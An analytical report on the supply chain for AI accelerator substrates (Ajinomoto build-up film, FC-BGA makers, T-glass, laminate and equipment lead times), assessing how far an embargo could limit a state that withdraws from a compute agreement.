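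Whether the claim holds until 2030 depends heavily on the extra shifts. A 50% expansion over the four years from 2026 allows output to grow about 11% a year, or less if today's output already includes part of the expansion. If a second shift also doubled output, production could triple, which allows growth of 32% a year. Suppose film for AI is a fifth of total demand today and grows 60% a year, while all other demand stays level. Total demand would then roughly double by 2030. The planned expansion alone would not cover that, but adding a second shift would.

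In a tight market, a withdrawing state would find it harder to build a stock of film unnoticed, because its orders would compete with those of Nvidia's suppliers. A cut-off would also cost Ajinomoto little, because it could sell the film to customers still waiting.

### Price

DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reports that Ajinomoto told substrate makers in May 2026 that it would raise film prices by 30% from the third quarter, and that Taiwanese makers confirmed the notice. Two months earlier, Palliser had publicly demanded an increase of more than 30%. In Digital Today's June article, however, Nakamura says the company should not raise prices merely because other materials cost more. He may have given the interview before the notice went out, or he may have had other reasons for the increase in mind.

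Film that was too expensive, he warned, could encourage customers to develop technologies that avoid it. An embargo would do so even more strongly.

How much the price increase matters to a substrate maker depends on the film's share of its costs, which Palliser puts at about 10% and Tom's Hardware at about 30%. Both use the term "bill of materials", but Palliser's breakdown also includes labour, depreciation and factory overheads. Both estimates could be right if materials made up a third of the total cost, with film at 10% of the total and 30% of the materials. In that case, a 30% price increase would add about 3% to the cost of a board. The estimates may also describe different boards. Palliser benefits from a low figure because it supports the case that customers can afford to pay more.

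Palliser estimates that the film makes up less than 0.1% of the price of a Blackwell, which it puts at $30,000 to $40,000, so the film would cost less than $30 to $40 per accelerator. A higher film price would not deter a state that was racing to build compute.

### Film per accelerator

The amount of film in a board is its area multiplied by its number of layers. The calculation below uses the sizes and layer counts in Palliser's presentation, which are close to the dimensions KGI gives for the same Nvidia products.

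- A Blackwell board measures 80 × 75 mm, or 0.006 m². With 14 layers it holds 0.084 m² of film.
- Palliser gives a yield of about 80% for large boards with many layers. Defective boards use up film as well, so each good board needs 0.084 ÷ 0.8 = 0.105 m².
- About 80% of the panel ends up as boards. A 510 by 515 mm panel has room for 36 boards of this size, which cover 82% of it. Dividing by 0.8 again gives 0.13 m².

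A million Blackwell-size packages therefore use about 131,000 m² of film. Ajinomoto makes 2 million m² a month, so it produces that much in two days. The table repeats the calculation for other products, assuming the same yield and panel use.

| Package | Size (mm) | Layers | Film in the board (m²) | Film used per good board (m²) | Days of output per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PC processor | 42.5 × 37.5 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
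| Nvidia Hopper | 55 × 55 | 12 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 80 × 75 | 14 | 0.084 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 155 × 75 | 18 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 4.9 |

The layer counts may include the two copper layers on the core, which need no film under them. A Blackwell board would then have 12 layers of film, and the estimate would fall by 14%. A lower yield would raise it. At 50%, each good Blackwell board would use 0.21 m², and a million would take just over three days of output. The estimate also counts all film equally, although thicker film needs more varnish and Ajinomoto does not publish its output by grade. If a fifth of its output were suitable for accelerators, a million Blackwell packages would take about ten days of that fifth.

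### Checking the sum against sales

Ajinomoto's electronic materials business, which is mostly film, had sales of ¥100.7 billion in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce. Palliser estimates that AI servers accounted for 29% of film sales that year, or roughly ¥29 billion.

Converting this to an area requires a price per square metre. On the August earnings call, the company said that sales in April to June 2026 were 150% of those a year earlier. An analyst on the call put sales in the last three quarters of the previous fiscal year at ¥79.2 billion. The full-year total was ¥100.7 billion, which leaves ¥21.5 billion for the first quarter, so sales in the latest quarter were about ¥32 billion. Output in the latest quarter was 6 million m², so the average price was about ¥5,400 per m², or $34.

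At that price, ¥29 billion buys 5.4 million m² of film, enough for about 41 million Blackwell-size packages. Nvidia had shipped an estimated 3.2 million Blackwells by the end of 2025, which would have used 0.42 million m², about one-thirteenth of the area implied by the revenue figure.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the category includes. AI servers also contain ordinary processors and networking chips on their own large substrates, and other companies make accelerators too. Palliser describes the category more broadly in its text, as AI servers and high-end computing.

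Price accounts for another part. If film for AI servers cost three times as much per square metre as other film, it would make up 29% of sales but only 12% of the area, or about 2.2 million m². That is still five times the amount for Blackwell alone. Electronic materials sales, which also include adhesives and magnetic materials, grew by 31% in the year to March 2026. Tom's Hardware gives 25% for film, so the other products must have grown faster. Substrate makers may also have bought more film than they used, especially if they expected a shortage or a price increase.

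None of this shows the area sum is wrong for a single board, but a state building an AI cluster needs more than accelerators. Dividing all 5.4 million m² by the 3.2 million Blackwells gives 1.7 m² each, or about 25 days of Ajinomoto's output per million accelerators. This is close to an upper limit, because it counts the film in every other AI chip as if Nvidia's Blackwells used it. At the average price, the film for each Blackwell would cost about $57, above Palliser's ceiling of $30 to $40, while the 0.13 m² in the area sum costs about $4.

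A stock of film would be small and cheap even at the upper limit of 1.7 m² per accelerator. If each layer on a roll is about 0.1 mm thick, including its carrier and cover, the film for a million Blackwell boards would take up about 13 cubic metres, less than half of a 20-foot shipping container. It would cost about $4.5 million at the average price, or several times that if accelerator grades are more expensive. At the upper limit, the stock would fill five or six containers. The smaller stock is 0.5% of Ajinomoto's yearly output and the larger is 7%, so anyone enforcing a cut-off would have to track film down to individual customers. A large substrate maker that received a fifth of Ajinomoto's film could supply enough for a million accelerators by passing on about ten days' deliveries, or about four months' at the upper limit.

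## The companies that make AI-grade substrates

A small group of companies makes FC-BGA substrates from build-up film, and not all of them can make the large boards with many layers that accelerators need. Tom's Hardware names six main specialists: Ibiden and Shinko in Japan, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus in Taiwan, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. The table also includes AT&S in Austria, LG Innotek in South Korea, and Shennan Circuits and Fastprint (also known as Xingsen) in China.

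| Company | Main FC-BGA factories | Large boards with many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Gifu, Japan | In volume, mainly for AI servers at its newest plant |
| Shinko | Nagano, Japan | In volume for server processors |
| Unimicron | Taiwan | In volume, Nvidia supplier |
| Nan Ya PCB | Taiwan; Kunshan, China | In volume, 11 build-up layers per side |
| Kinsus | Taoyuan, Taiwan | In volume, Nvidia supplier |
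| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Busan and Sejong, South Korea; Vietnam | In volume, up to 20 layers |
| AT&S | Chongqing, China; Kulim, Malaysia; Austria | In volume for server processors |
| LG Innotek | Gumi, South Korea | Shown in 2026, production for AI chips planned for 2027 |
| Shennan Circuits | Guangzhou, China | Up to 20 layers in production, 22 to 26 in trials (2025) |
| Fastprint | Guangzhou and Zhuhai, China | Samples and small batches (2025) |

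An embargo on finished boards would require Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to act together, along with Austria, Malaysia and Vietnam, where some of the companies have plants. If one of these governments refused to join, factories in its territory could supply a withdrawing state only by taking boards away from existing customers, because those factories are already full.

### Chinese and American capacity

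Chinese companies make many substrates, but most are a simpler type used for memory and phone chips, based on a laminate called BT (bismaleimide triazine). Their FC-BGA business is much younger. Shennan Circuits told investors in 2025 that it could mass-produce FC-BGA boards with up to 20 layers and was developing and sampling boards with 22 to 26. Fastprint also claimed it could produce boards with up to 20 layers, but it was still delivering samples and small batches that year.

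Twenty layers would be enough for a Blackwell-class board, which has about 14. But a company that can make a 20-layer board may not be able to make one 80 mm per side with a good yield. Neither statement gives monthly output by board size, and both companies have an interest in sounding advanced to shareholders. They have probably progressed since 2025. A reasonable guess is that China could make accelerator boards on its own lines today, at a lower yield than Ibiden's and in quantities that nobody outside the companies can state with confidence.

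Foreign companies have plants in China too. AT&S makes boards for processors in Chongqing, and Nan Ya PCB has a factory in Kunshan. If China withdrew from an agreement, it could take over these plants and their trained workers, so an embargo on build-up film would affect it more than any other measure.

The United States has almost no factories that make organic FC-BGA boards in volume. The Defense Department has funded small producers such as Calumet Electronics in Michigan and GreenSource Fabrication in New Hampshire, mainly for military electronics. Absolics, a subsidiary of the Korean company SKC, has a plant in Georgia for substrates with glass cores, which the industry is still exploring, according to Tom's Hardware.

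American packaging capacity is growing faster. Nvidia has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor for expansion in Arizona and South Korea, according to NVIDIA (2026). All the substrate expansions Nvidia has announced are in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Amkor's Arizona lines will therefore depend on imported substrates, which leaves the United States exposed to a substrate embargo but hardly to a film embargo.

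American companies have contractual claims on foreign factories because they have paid for part of them. To impose an embargo, the exporting governments would have to override those contracts. They could probably do so legally, but the companies would lose billions of dollars' worth of prepaid capacity and would lobby against the embargo.

### How long a new factory takes

The best-documented case is Ibiden's Ono plant in Gifu Prefecture. Ibiden (2025) gives four dates: it acquired the site in September 2021, started construction in December 2022, completed the plant in January 2025 and planned to start mass production in stages from October 2025. The whole sequence took 49 months:

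- Site purchase to start of construction: 15 months.
- Construction: 25 months.
- Completed plant to first mass production: 9 months.

The building is expensive and slow to construct partly because some areas must be about as clean as a chip factory. Ibiden also put the building on rubber pads to protect it from earthquakes and on a platform about 4.5 metres above ground level to protect it from floods. A state in a hurry could leave out some of this protection and shorten the 15 months before construction by using land it already owned.

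The last nine months cover trial production, approval by the first customers and any tool installation left after completion. Ibiden does not say how long each took. The company was an experienced maker whose customers already knew its boards, so nine months is an optimistic estimate for other companies. But substrate demand was weak for part of the construction period, and Ibiden may have seen little reason to hurry.

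Expansions at existing sites have shorter planned timelines. The times in the table run from the announcement or contract to the first planned output, except for Ono's original plant, where the time runs from the site purchase.

| Project | Starting date | First output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Ono (new plant) | September 2021 | October 2025 | 49 |
| Ibiden, Ono (expansion) | 2026 | First quarter of 2028 | 15–26 |
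| Unimicron | October 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | 6–8 |
| Kinsus, Taoyuan | November 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 8–13 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Sejong | September 2026 | September 2028 | 24 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Vietnam | September 2026 | June 2030 | 45 |

The dates for Ibiden's expansion and for Unimicron come from Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AI半導体の基板生産能力を2.5倍に イビデンなど6社と供給体制強化* (2026), and Samsung's from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*. Every row except the first is a plan, and factory plans tend to slip. The short timelines also understate how long an expansion takes, because a company that promises output in eight months has usually ordered its machines well before the announcement.

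Waiting for machines may now be the slowest part of opening a factory. According to 聯合新聞網's *載板缺貨風暴才剛開始 外資高喊快「買」這二檔ABF載板廠*, Goldman Sachs reports that deliveries of the vacuum laminators that press film onto panels stretch to 2031. A factory that starts in 2027 or 2028 must therefore have already ordered its laminators or own some it can use. A state that ordered its first laminators after withdrawing would join the end of the queue, if the makers sold to it at all.

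### From first output to full output

A new line's first output is a small fraction of what it eventually makes. Unimicron expects to reach its planned capacity in mid-2028, about a year after the new capacity starts. Kinsus plans to start production in the second half of 2027 and have all its additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028, 7 to 14 months later.

During that period, more machines start running and engineers find out why boards fail. Neither company says how much of the ramp each accounts for. Raising the yield per layer of a 14-layer board from 97% to 98% raises its total yield from 65% to 75%, so engineers have to find small defects in every step. They often learn whether a change worked only weeks later, when the panel reaches its final test.

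Experienced workers are scarce. PCB makers, whose processes overlap with those of substrate makers, have raised salaries by 20 to 30% to keep skilled employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* (2026), which summarises a report by Nikkei Asia. Companies also increasingly struggle to hire engineers for new plants. A state could order engineers to work on accelerator boards only if it already had them.

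LG Innotek's experience gives a rough idea of how long a newcomer needs to reach the most advanced substrates. The company already made other kinds of substrate when it announced its investment in FC-BGA in February 2022. In September 2026 it unveiled an AI accelerator board measuring more than 100 mm per side and was discussing supply with potential customers. It plans to start mass production of boards for AI training and inference chips in 2027 and to expand into high-value server boards by 2028. On that schedule, a large, experienced company with access to film and machines and no embargo would take about five years to go from the investment decision to AI-grade boards. For part of that time, the market was weak and customers did not need another supplier.

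Customer approval is hard to measure separately. Chip designers test boards from a new line before accepting them, and can repeat some tests when an approved supplier moves a product to another factory. A government buying accelerators for its own use could accept more risk and skip some tests, but it would then find any weak boards in its data centres instead of in the laboratory.

### The shortage of 2026

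Intel's report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the third quarter of 2026 contains some of the firmest evidence that substrates limit output. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Intel disclosed in the filing that shortages of packaging substrates kept it from fully meeting demand for its data-centre processors. Intel expects shortages of key components, including substrates and memory chips, to last through 2027.

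After the quarter ended, Intel signed two agreements to secure substrates, committing an estimated $5.3 billion to $6.1 billion, of which it plans to pay about $3.3 billion by the end of 2027. Goldman estimates that the global market for ABF substrates was worth $7.7 billion in 2025. Intel had already said in July that it was "meaningfully increasing" its investment in equipment, clean rooms and substrates (Intel (2026)).

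The shortage slowed Intel's growth but did not stop it. Revenue from data-centre and AI products was $7.3 billion in the third quarter, nearly 80% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (2026). Intel is also short of wafers and is adding capacity for its server processors in Ireland and Oregon. It has not said how many more processors it would have sold with enough substrates.

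Intel's chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, expects things to improve in 2028. In MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push* (2026), he says that substrate suppliers need capital to expand and that Intel is asking its own customers for cash to support them.

In February, Goldman forecast gaps between supply and demand of 10%, 21% and 42%, as NOWnews' *高盛點名ABF供不應求！缺口擴大 景碩、南電、欣興目標價全上修* reports. By July the bank had raised these to 14% for the second half of 2026, 34% for 2027 and 51% for 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *外資拋震撼彈！ABF載板爆「史詩級缺貨潮」 台廠目標價翻倍飆*, and it kept the new figures in September. Lead times had grown from three or four months at the start of the year to 12 months.

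The news reports do not say whether the gap is a share of demand, in which case factories could fill 49% of orders in 2028, or a share of supply, in which case they could fill 66%. Either way, the figure is based on demand at the expected prices, so part of the gap will disappear when buyers postpone orders or pay manufacturers to expand. The July forecast also came before the Samsung and Nvidia expansions announced from September onwards, some of which will produce boards in 2028. Samsung Electro-Mechanics says its planned expansion will still not meet all its customers' demand.

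Goldman expects much of the market's growth to come from higher prices. It forecasts a market of $33 billion in 2028, 4.3 times that of 2025. It also expects contract prices to rise by 10 to 15% every quarter from the third quarter of 2026 to at least the end of 2027. Six such increases would multiply prices by 1.8 to 2.3. If the mix of products stays the same, volume in 2028 would then be only about 1.9 to 2.4 times that of 2025.

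SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026), a collection of industry statistics, shows that the combined revenue of Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus rose 34% in the year to April 2026 but was still below its previous peak. The average price of a Taiwanese substrate was also lower than in the 2022 shortage. The number of substrates made in Taiwan was roughly flat because PCs determine the volume. Data-centre boards raised the average price, and the 2026 shortage thus began with the boards that are hardest to make.

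### Who has reserved the capacity

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced that it would increase the substrate capacity for its products 2.5 times in three years through agreements with Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* lists these among the world's five largest substrate makers. The increase is for all three suppliers combined. Tom's Hardware's article on circuit boards applies it to Unimicron alone, which is probably a misreading.

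Nvidia's agreements with substrate makers differ in who pays for what. Nvidia is prepaying several billion dollars to Ibiden, which aims to triple capacity at Ono. It will invest jointly with Samsung Electro-Mechanics in dedicated substrate lines for AI processors and network switches, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026). Its contract with Unimicron secures capacity that supports the company's expansion. In November, Nvidia added an agreement with Kinsus, which plans to raise its capacity dedicated to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level.

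Some of this capacity already exists, since Samsung will supply Nvidia from its current Korean lines before the new factories open. By 2028, a significant part of Samsung's annual substrate output will go to Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds Samsung Electro-Mechanics to substrate supply chain* (2026). Other customers will have to find some of their substrates elsewhere.

A 2.5-fold increase may be barely enough for Nvidia. The brokerage Fubon estimates that Nvidia will supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, up about 50% from 8.2 million in 2026. If its boards also went from Blackwell size to Rubin size over that period, each would be about 50% larger, and Nvidia would need 2.3 times the total board area. If the boards also went from 14 layers to 18, it would need 2.9 times the layer area. The real increase will be smaller because Nvidia already ships some Rubin products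 in 2026. The substrate maker has not said whether its 2.5-fold figure counts boards or area.

Long-term contracts also cover much of the output that Nvidia has not bought. Goldman estimates that they cover more than 70% of Unimicron's ABF substrate shipments. At Kinsus, customers without long-term contracts account for about 30% of ABF substrate revenue. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, expects the pressure to last through 2028, when the chip designers' and cloud companies' reservations end.

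A withdrawing state without contracts would face something like a mild embargo in 2027 and 2028, even if no government imposed one. It would have to wait a year or more or pay spot prices, which Goldman expects to rise by at least 20% a quarter. Paying more could still get it some boards, because 30% of a large maker's revenue represents many boards and an accelerator is worth far more than its substrate. A formal embargo would have to close this spot market.

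The contracts also help with enforcement. When a customer has paid for a production line, the substrate maker knows which boards the line produces and where they go. An unexplained order for boards with an unfamiliar pad layout would be easier to notice than an unexplained order for film.

### Moving PC and network lines to accelerators

A state with substrate factories could order them to make substrates for accelerators instead of PCs. *缺口巨大！高盛对这个行业的预测太超前了！* (米筐投资, 2026), a Chinese investment blog post, cites unspecified survey data showing that PCs accounted for 61% of demand for ABF substrates in 2020 and may fall to 10% by 2028. The blog expects AI chips and server processors to reach 85% by 2028, whereas Goldman expects AI servers and general server processors to reach 62%, up from 26% in 2025, though the categories may differ. Under these forecasts, everything else, including PCs,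 ordinary networking and cars, would make up between 15 and 38% of demand in 2028.

Some of this shift already comes from diverting PC capacity. PC demand is weak, and Intel expects the market to shrink by 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027. Intel is moving some wafer capacity in Oregon from laptop to server processors and expects output in the second half of 2027, so the change takes most of a year even within one company. A state that withdrew in 2028 would have fewer PC lines to convert than one that withdrew in 2026, unless its own factories had lagged behind the market.

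Each build-up pass produces few accelerator boards because the boards are large. A 510 by 515 mm panel holds 156 of the 42.5 by 37.5 mm boards used for an Intel PC processor, and needs five passes to build their ten layers. The same panel holds 36 Blackwell-size boards and needs seven passes. One pass therefore produces 31 PC boards or 5 Blackwell boards, before defects.

Defects make the exchange worse, because a Blackwell board has 5.3 times as much layer area as the PC board. A line that yields 90% on PC boards would yield 57% on Blackwell boards at the same defect density (0.9 to the power of 5.3). With both effects, the line time that produces ten million good PC boards would produce about one million good Blackwell boards. For a Rubin board with 18 layers, the yield would fall to 34%.

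Even so, the PC market is about 250 million machines a year, and Intel expects it to fall by about 21% over two years, or 50 million boards. At ten PC boards to one Blackwell board, that would free enough line time for about five million Blackwell boards, compared with Fubon's estimate of 8.2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2026. This is an upper bound, because many laptop processors sit on smaller boards with fewer layers, which would free fewer passes, and the idle lines are spread over several countries and companies.

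Old lines also lack some of the necessary equipment and skills. Their exposure machines may not be able to align fine patterns on a panel that has distorted over seven or more passes. The factory would have to readjust its drilling and chemical baths for a low-loss film grade, and it may lack presses that keep large boards flat. It can buy or borrow some of this equipment, but Wu (2026) already identifies equipment as the new constraint on supply in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*.

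Film would not be an additional obstacle. Each pass uses the same area of film per panel regardless of board size, so a converted line uses about as much film as before, but of a different grade.

Lines for network chips and server processors are better candidates for conversion. Their boards are already large and many-layered, and network chips need low signal loss as much as accelerators do. Samsung's agreement with Nvidia covers both AI processors and switches. According to Nvidia, the two companies amended it in November to improve operations at existing factories, which suggests that such lines can move to accelerator products without a new building. But an AI cluster also needs server processors, and switches to connect its chips, so a state could convert only the capacity that served ordinary data centres and telecom equipment.

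China has the most to gain from conversion because it has PC and server lines on its territory, some of them foreign-owned. It could qualify accelerator boards on those lines in advance and keep making PC boards on them until the day it withdrew. Inspectors who counted only accelerators would not notice the preparation. The United States could not do the same with factories at home, so it would have to stockpile finished boards or persuade its suppliers to keep shipping.

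## Glass cloth, core laminate and production machines

Substrate factories were short of more than build-up film in 2026, and film was probably not their scarcest input. At the TPCA Show, a circuit-board trade fair that opened in Taipei on 20 October, Unimicron's chairman, S.C. Chien, said low-expansion glass cloth, copper-clad laminate and ABF were in short supply. He also said that some machines now take 30 months to arrive, according to 聯合新聞網's *欣興董座：AI 帶動硬體黃金時期 2027年PCB載板材料缺口20%*.

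A factory that is cut off from cloth, laminate and film has to stop once it uses up its stock. Its machines last for a decade or more, so if it cannot buy new ones it can still make boards until it runs out of spare parts, but it cannot expand. A withdrawing state that already has substrate lines would therefore worry mostly about materials, while one building its first factory would need both materials and machines.

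### Low-expansion glass cloth

Woven glass gives the core its stiffness. Ordinary circuit boards use E-glass, which expands by about 5.6 millionths of its length per °C. T-glass, made by the Japanese company Nittobo (Nitto Boseki), contains more silica and alumina and expands by about 2.8 millionths. As a package cools from soldering at 250°C, 80 mm of E-glass shrinks by about 0.10 mm, while the same length of T-glass shrinks by 0.05 mm, about as much as silicon. The resin in the core shrinks much more than the glass, and the fibres hold it back.

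Glass cloth production starts in a furnace that melts sand, alumina and other minerals. T-glass needs a hotter furnace than E-glass because it contains more silica and alumina. The melt flows through a heated platinum-alloy plate with hundreds of tiny holes, and a winder pulls each stream into a filament a few micrometres thick. Machines coat the filaments, twist them into yarn and weave the yarn into cloth. The cloth maker then burns off the coating and applies a silane, a chemical that helps resin stick to glass.

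Small faults in the cloth can ruin an expensive board. A gas bubble in the molten glass stretches into a hollow filament. If a drill cuts through the filament, plating solution can creep along the inside and eventually short-circuit two holes. A new producer has to make such faults rare before laminate makers will accept its cloth for large cores, so it may own furnaces and looms for some time without adding to the supply for accelerators.

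A state without T-glass could still build cores with ordinary cloth and accept more warpage. Warpage grows with the square of package length, so if ordinary cloth doubled it, a package about 57 mm per side would warp as much as an 80 mm package with T-glass. The smaller package is close to the size of Nvidia's Hopper. The state could also use a thicker core or a heavier stiffener. Losing T-glass would push it towards smaller packages and lower assembly yields, but it could still make accelerators.

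### Nittobo's expansion

Nittobo has about 90% of the T-glass market, according to TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages*. t.media puts its share of cloth used in ABF substrates at roughly 70%, so Nittobo may have less control over the supply for accelerator cores than the 90% figure suggests. But TrendForce cites a report that only Nittobo can reliably mass-produce the top grade, which large packages need most.

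Nittobo has to expand both melting and weaving. In 2024 it decided to build furnaces in Taiwan, and in 2025 it announced a ¥15 billion ($96 million) investment to raise capacity at its Fukushima site up to threefold, with new facilities due in 2027, according to TrendForce, citing Nikkei. (t.media's figure of ¥150 billion is probably an error.) The company ships yarn from Taiwan to Japan for weaving. It has also hired a competitor, Nan Ya Plastics of Taiwan, which should weave about 20% of Nittobo's cloth by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

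Estimates of when the new cloth will arrive range from early 2027 to the third quarter. The earlier dates probably refer to the first machines starting up and the later ones to useful volumes. In November 2026 Nittobo added another ¥20 billion, which should bring T-glass capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*.

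That plan implies growth of 38% a year for four years, while Ajinomoto's planned expansion is about 11% a year without extra shifts. New boards need more film per unit of area because they have more layers, but each still has only one core. A Rubin Ultra board contains 2.5 times as much film as a Blackwell board but, at equal core thickness, only 1.9 times as much core. Cloth looks scarcer than film in 2026, but film could be the scarcer of the two by 2029.

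### Rival cloth makers

Taiwan Glass is spending another NT$2 billion (about $60 million) on low-expansion and low-loss cloth, and its chairman, Lin Bo-feng, expects the shortage to last until the end of 2027, according to Central News Agency's *Taiwan Glass to Expand High-End Fiberglass Fabric Capacity* (2026). Wang's *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (2026) reports that the company was short of capacity in June. Nan Ya Plastics and Fulltech, also in Taiwan, are moving into T-glass, but t.media describes them as limited by scale and yield. In Japan, Asahi Kasei also makes special cloth, mainly low-loss grades for circuit boards.

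China's best-known producer is Grace Fabric Technology. It is unclear how much of its low-expansion cloth is good enough for large accelerator cores. If China withdrew, it could give those cores priority over phones and other products, and they would need far less cloth than the whole Chinese market uses.

Nittobo's rivals are also trying to match a product that is still improving. Nittobo plans to launch a T-glass with even lower thermal expansion as early as 2028, according to Chiang and Kuo in *Nittobo targets 2028 launch for next-generation glass fiber cloth*. A state that only wanted working accelerators could still use cloth that matched the existing grade.

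### Core laminate, copper foil and plating chemicals

A laminate maker draws the cloth through liquid resin and dries it into prepreg. It then stacks the sheets between copper foils and presses them together under heat. A 1,200 µm core takes twelve sheets of about 100 µm each. Resonac, formerly Hitachi Chemical, is the leading supplier of cores for FC-BGA boards. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical developed the BT laminate common in memory and phone substrates and also sells low-expansion grades. Other makers include Panasonic in Japan and Doosan in South Korea. All of them need low-expansion cloth, so new presses do not help them much while Nittobo is sold out.

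Industry observers at the Taipei show expected high-end laminate to remain in short supply until after 2029, though buyers could still get it if they paid enough (聯合新聞網, *高階CCL產能將缺到2029年*, 2026). Most of the shortage is in laminate for server circuit boards, which have 40 to 60 layers or more, compared with about 12 in a PC (Global Electronics Association, 2026). Cores are a small part of the laminate market, but they compete with those boards for weaving capacity.

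Cured laminate keeps much longer than build-up film because its resin has already hardened. The main risks are moisture, which baking removes, and copper oxidation, which a factory can clean off. With the yield and panel use assumed earlier for film, a million Blackwell boards need about 9,400 m² of core. At 1.2 mm thick, that is 11 cubic metres and roughly 22 tonnes, which fits in one 20-foot container. An undrilled core suits any design that needs its thickness. A state could therefore stockpile cores against an embargo on cloth or laminate before choosing an accelerator, provided it could find a seller during the shortage.

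Copper foil matters mainly for the core, because the semi-additive process deposits the copper in the build-up layers from solution. Wang and Hsiao report in *Japan's Nittobo and Mitsui expand capacity amid AI server material shortages* that Mitsui Mining & Smelting, a leading Japanese foil maker, has raised its expansion plans. Analysts expect a supply gap of about 20% in 2027 for foil, laminate, glass cloth and the drill bits that cut holes in cores, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI推升PCB規格大升級！材料缺口擴大 這些台廠搶商機*. Makers in Taiwan, South Korea and China also sell foil, and a substrate factory needs only two sheets per core.

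The plating chemicals come from several companies, including Atotech in Germany, Uyemura and JCU in Japan, and MacDermid Alpha in the United States. Chien did not list the chemicals among the bottlenecks. They would be a weak target for an embargo, because a factory could change supplier by readjusting its baths, which might take some months.

### Who makes the machines

Japanese companies lead in most of the specialised equipment. Mitsubishi Electric and Via Mechanics are the main makers of carbon-dioxide laser drills, and ESI, part of the American company MKS, sells competing machines. Nikko-Materials and Meiki make the vacuum laminators, and C Sun of Taiwan is a challenger. Ushio, Orc and Screen in Japan make exposure tools, as does Orbotech in Israel, which belongs to KLA. Atotech, also part of MKS, and the Japanese firm Almex are among the makers of plating lines.

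China has its own machine makers, such as Han's CNC for laser drills, Circuit Fabology for exposure machines and Dongwei for plating lines. They have sold mostly to makers of ordinary circuit boards, whose wiring is coarser than a substrate's, so a substrate factory might get lower yields with their machines.

In September, Chien said the great majority of key equipment and T-glass comes from Japan, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, according to 聯合新聞網. Unimicron had visited them more than ten times to ask for more output. Such firms may hesitate to build a new plant for a boom that could end before the plant opens. Japan alone could also cut off the film, most of the T-glass and many of the machines.

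### The 30-month figure

Chien said that delivery times for certain machines had stretched to 30 months, that more than 80% of equipment takes longer to arrive than before, and that for 20% the wait has doubled. About a week later, Nikkei Asia quoted an unnamed circuit-board maker who said that some orders for boards, rather than machines, would take 30 months, and that figure then spread in headlines about PCs. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* separates the two claims and notes that the one about boards comes from a single supplier describing some of its orders.

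Some substrate machines used to take six months to arrive, and the longest wait is now also 30 months, according to Korean press reports cited in 聯合新聞網's *ABF載板設備交期暴增5倍達30個月*, an article that promotes a fund invested in circuit-board companies. If six months was typical, Chien's percentages suggest that about four-fifths of the machines still arrive within a year. But a factory can't open until its full set of machines is running.

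The same Korean reports attribute the long delivery times to components. More advanced machines depend more on Japanese parts, which arrive at different times and in some cases take over half a year. Another Korean report, relayed by the Russian site CNews, gives a delivery time of 40 months for some Japanese components used in laser processing. Customers have offered to pay more for faster delivery, but the suppliers have no spare capacity. Laser drills for substrates are a plausible candidate for the 30-month machines, though the report does not specify them. Vacuum laminators are another, since Goldman reports deliveries running to 2031. Wah Lee, a distributor, said in September that deliveries of circuit-board equipment were already booked into 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *華立搭 AI 商機半導體材料多元成長 董座看旺2027年* (2026).

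Samsung Electro-Mechanics has a 24-month plan for its substrate plant in Sejong. The investment period ends in May 2028, four months before mass production, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to invest $3.14 bil. for substrate plant in Sejong* (2026). A machine ordered at the start with a 30-month wait would arrive in March 2029, six months after production is due to begin. Unless Samsung ordered its slowest machines earlier, obtained priority from their makers or found alternatives, its schedule will slip.

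Long waits for equipment can also disappear. Bloomberg's *Chip Supplier to Apple, Intel Warns of Tight Capacity Till 2027* (2022) reports that Michael Shen, then Unimicron's president, quoted a wait of two to three years for new equipment in February 2022 and said the company's capacity was full until at least 2027. Demand for substrates weakened soon afterwards. Some of today's orders may be duplicates that buyers will cancel when supply improves, so a state that withdrew during a slump could find machines much faster than one that withdrew in 2027.

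### Materials or machines

Wu argues that equipment is replacing materials as the bottleneck because AI chips have more cores and data connections and fit together in more complex ways, which requires larger boards. Larger boards take more machine time, so factories need additional drills and laminators just to maintain their output. Substrate makers are also no longer short of money. Intel, Nvidia and AMD have reportedly paid deposits of more than NT$100 billion (about $3 billion) to Taiwan's substrate makers, which have announced plants worth NT$161.2 billion this year, according to Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026), an investor newsletter. These plants are all ordering the same machines at once.

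Kinsus took the opposite view at the Taipei show. According to the newsletter, the company called its equipment risk "relatively controllable" and T-glass the real danger, and expected the 5 to 15% supply gap in T-glass to widen in 2027. Chien estimated a 2027 shortfall of about 20% in the most critical materials, depending on demand. The Global Electronics Association agrees that more factories alone would not end the shortage, because new lines need the same scarce glass, resin, foil and laminate. Its evidence concerns circuit boards in general, so it supports Kinsus only indirectly.

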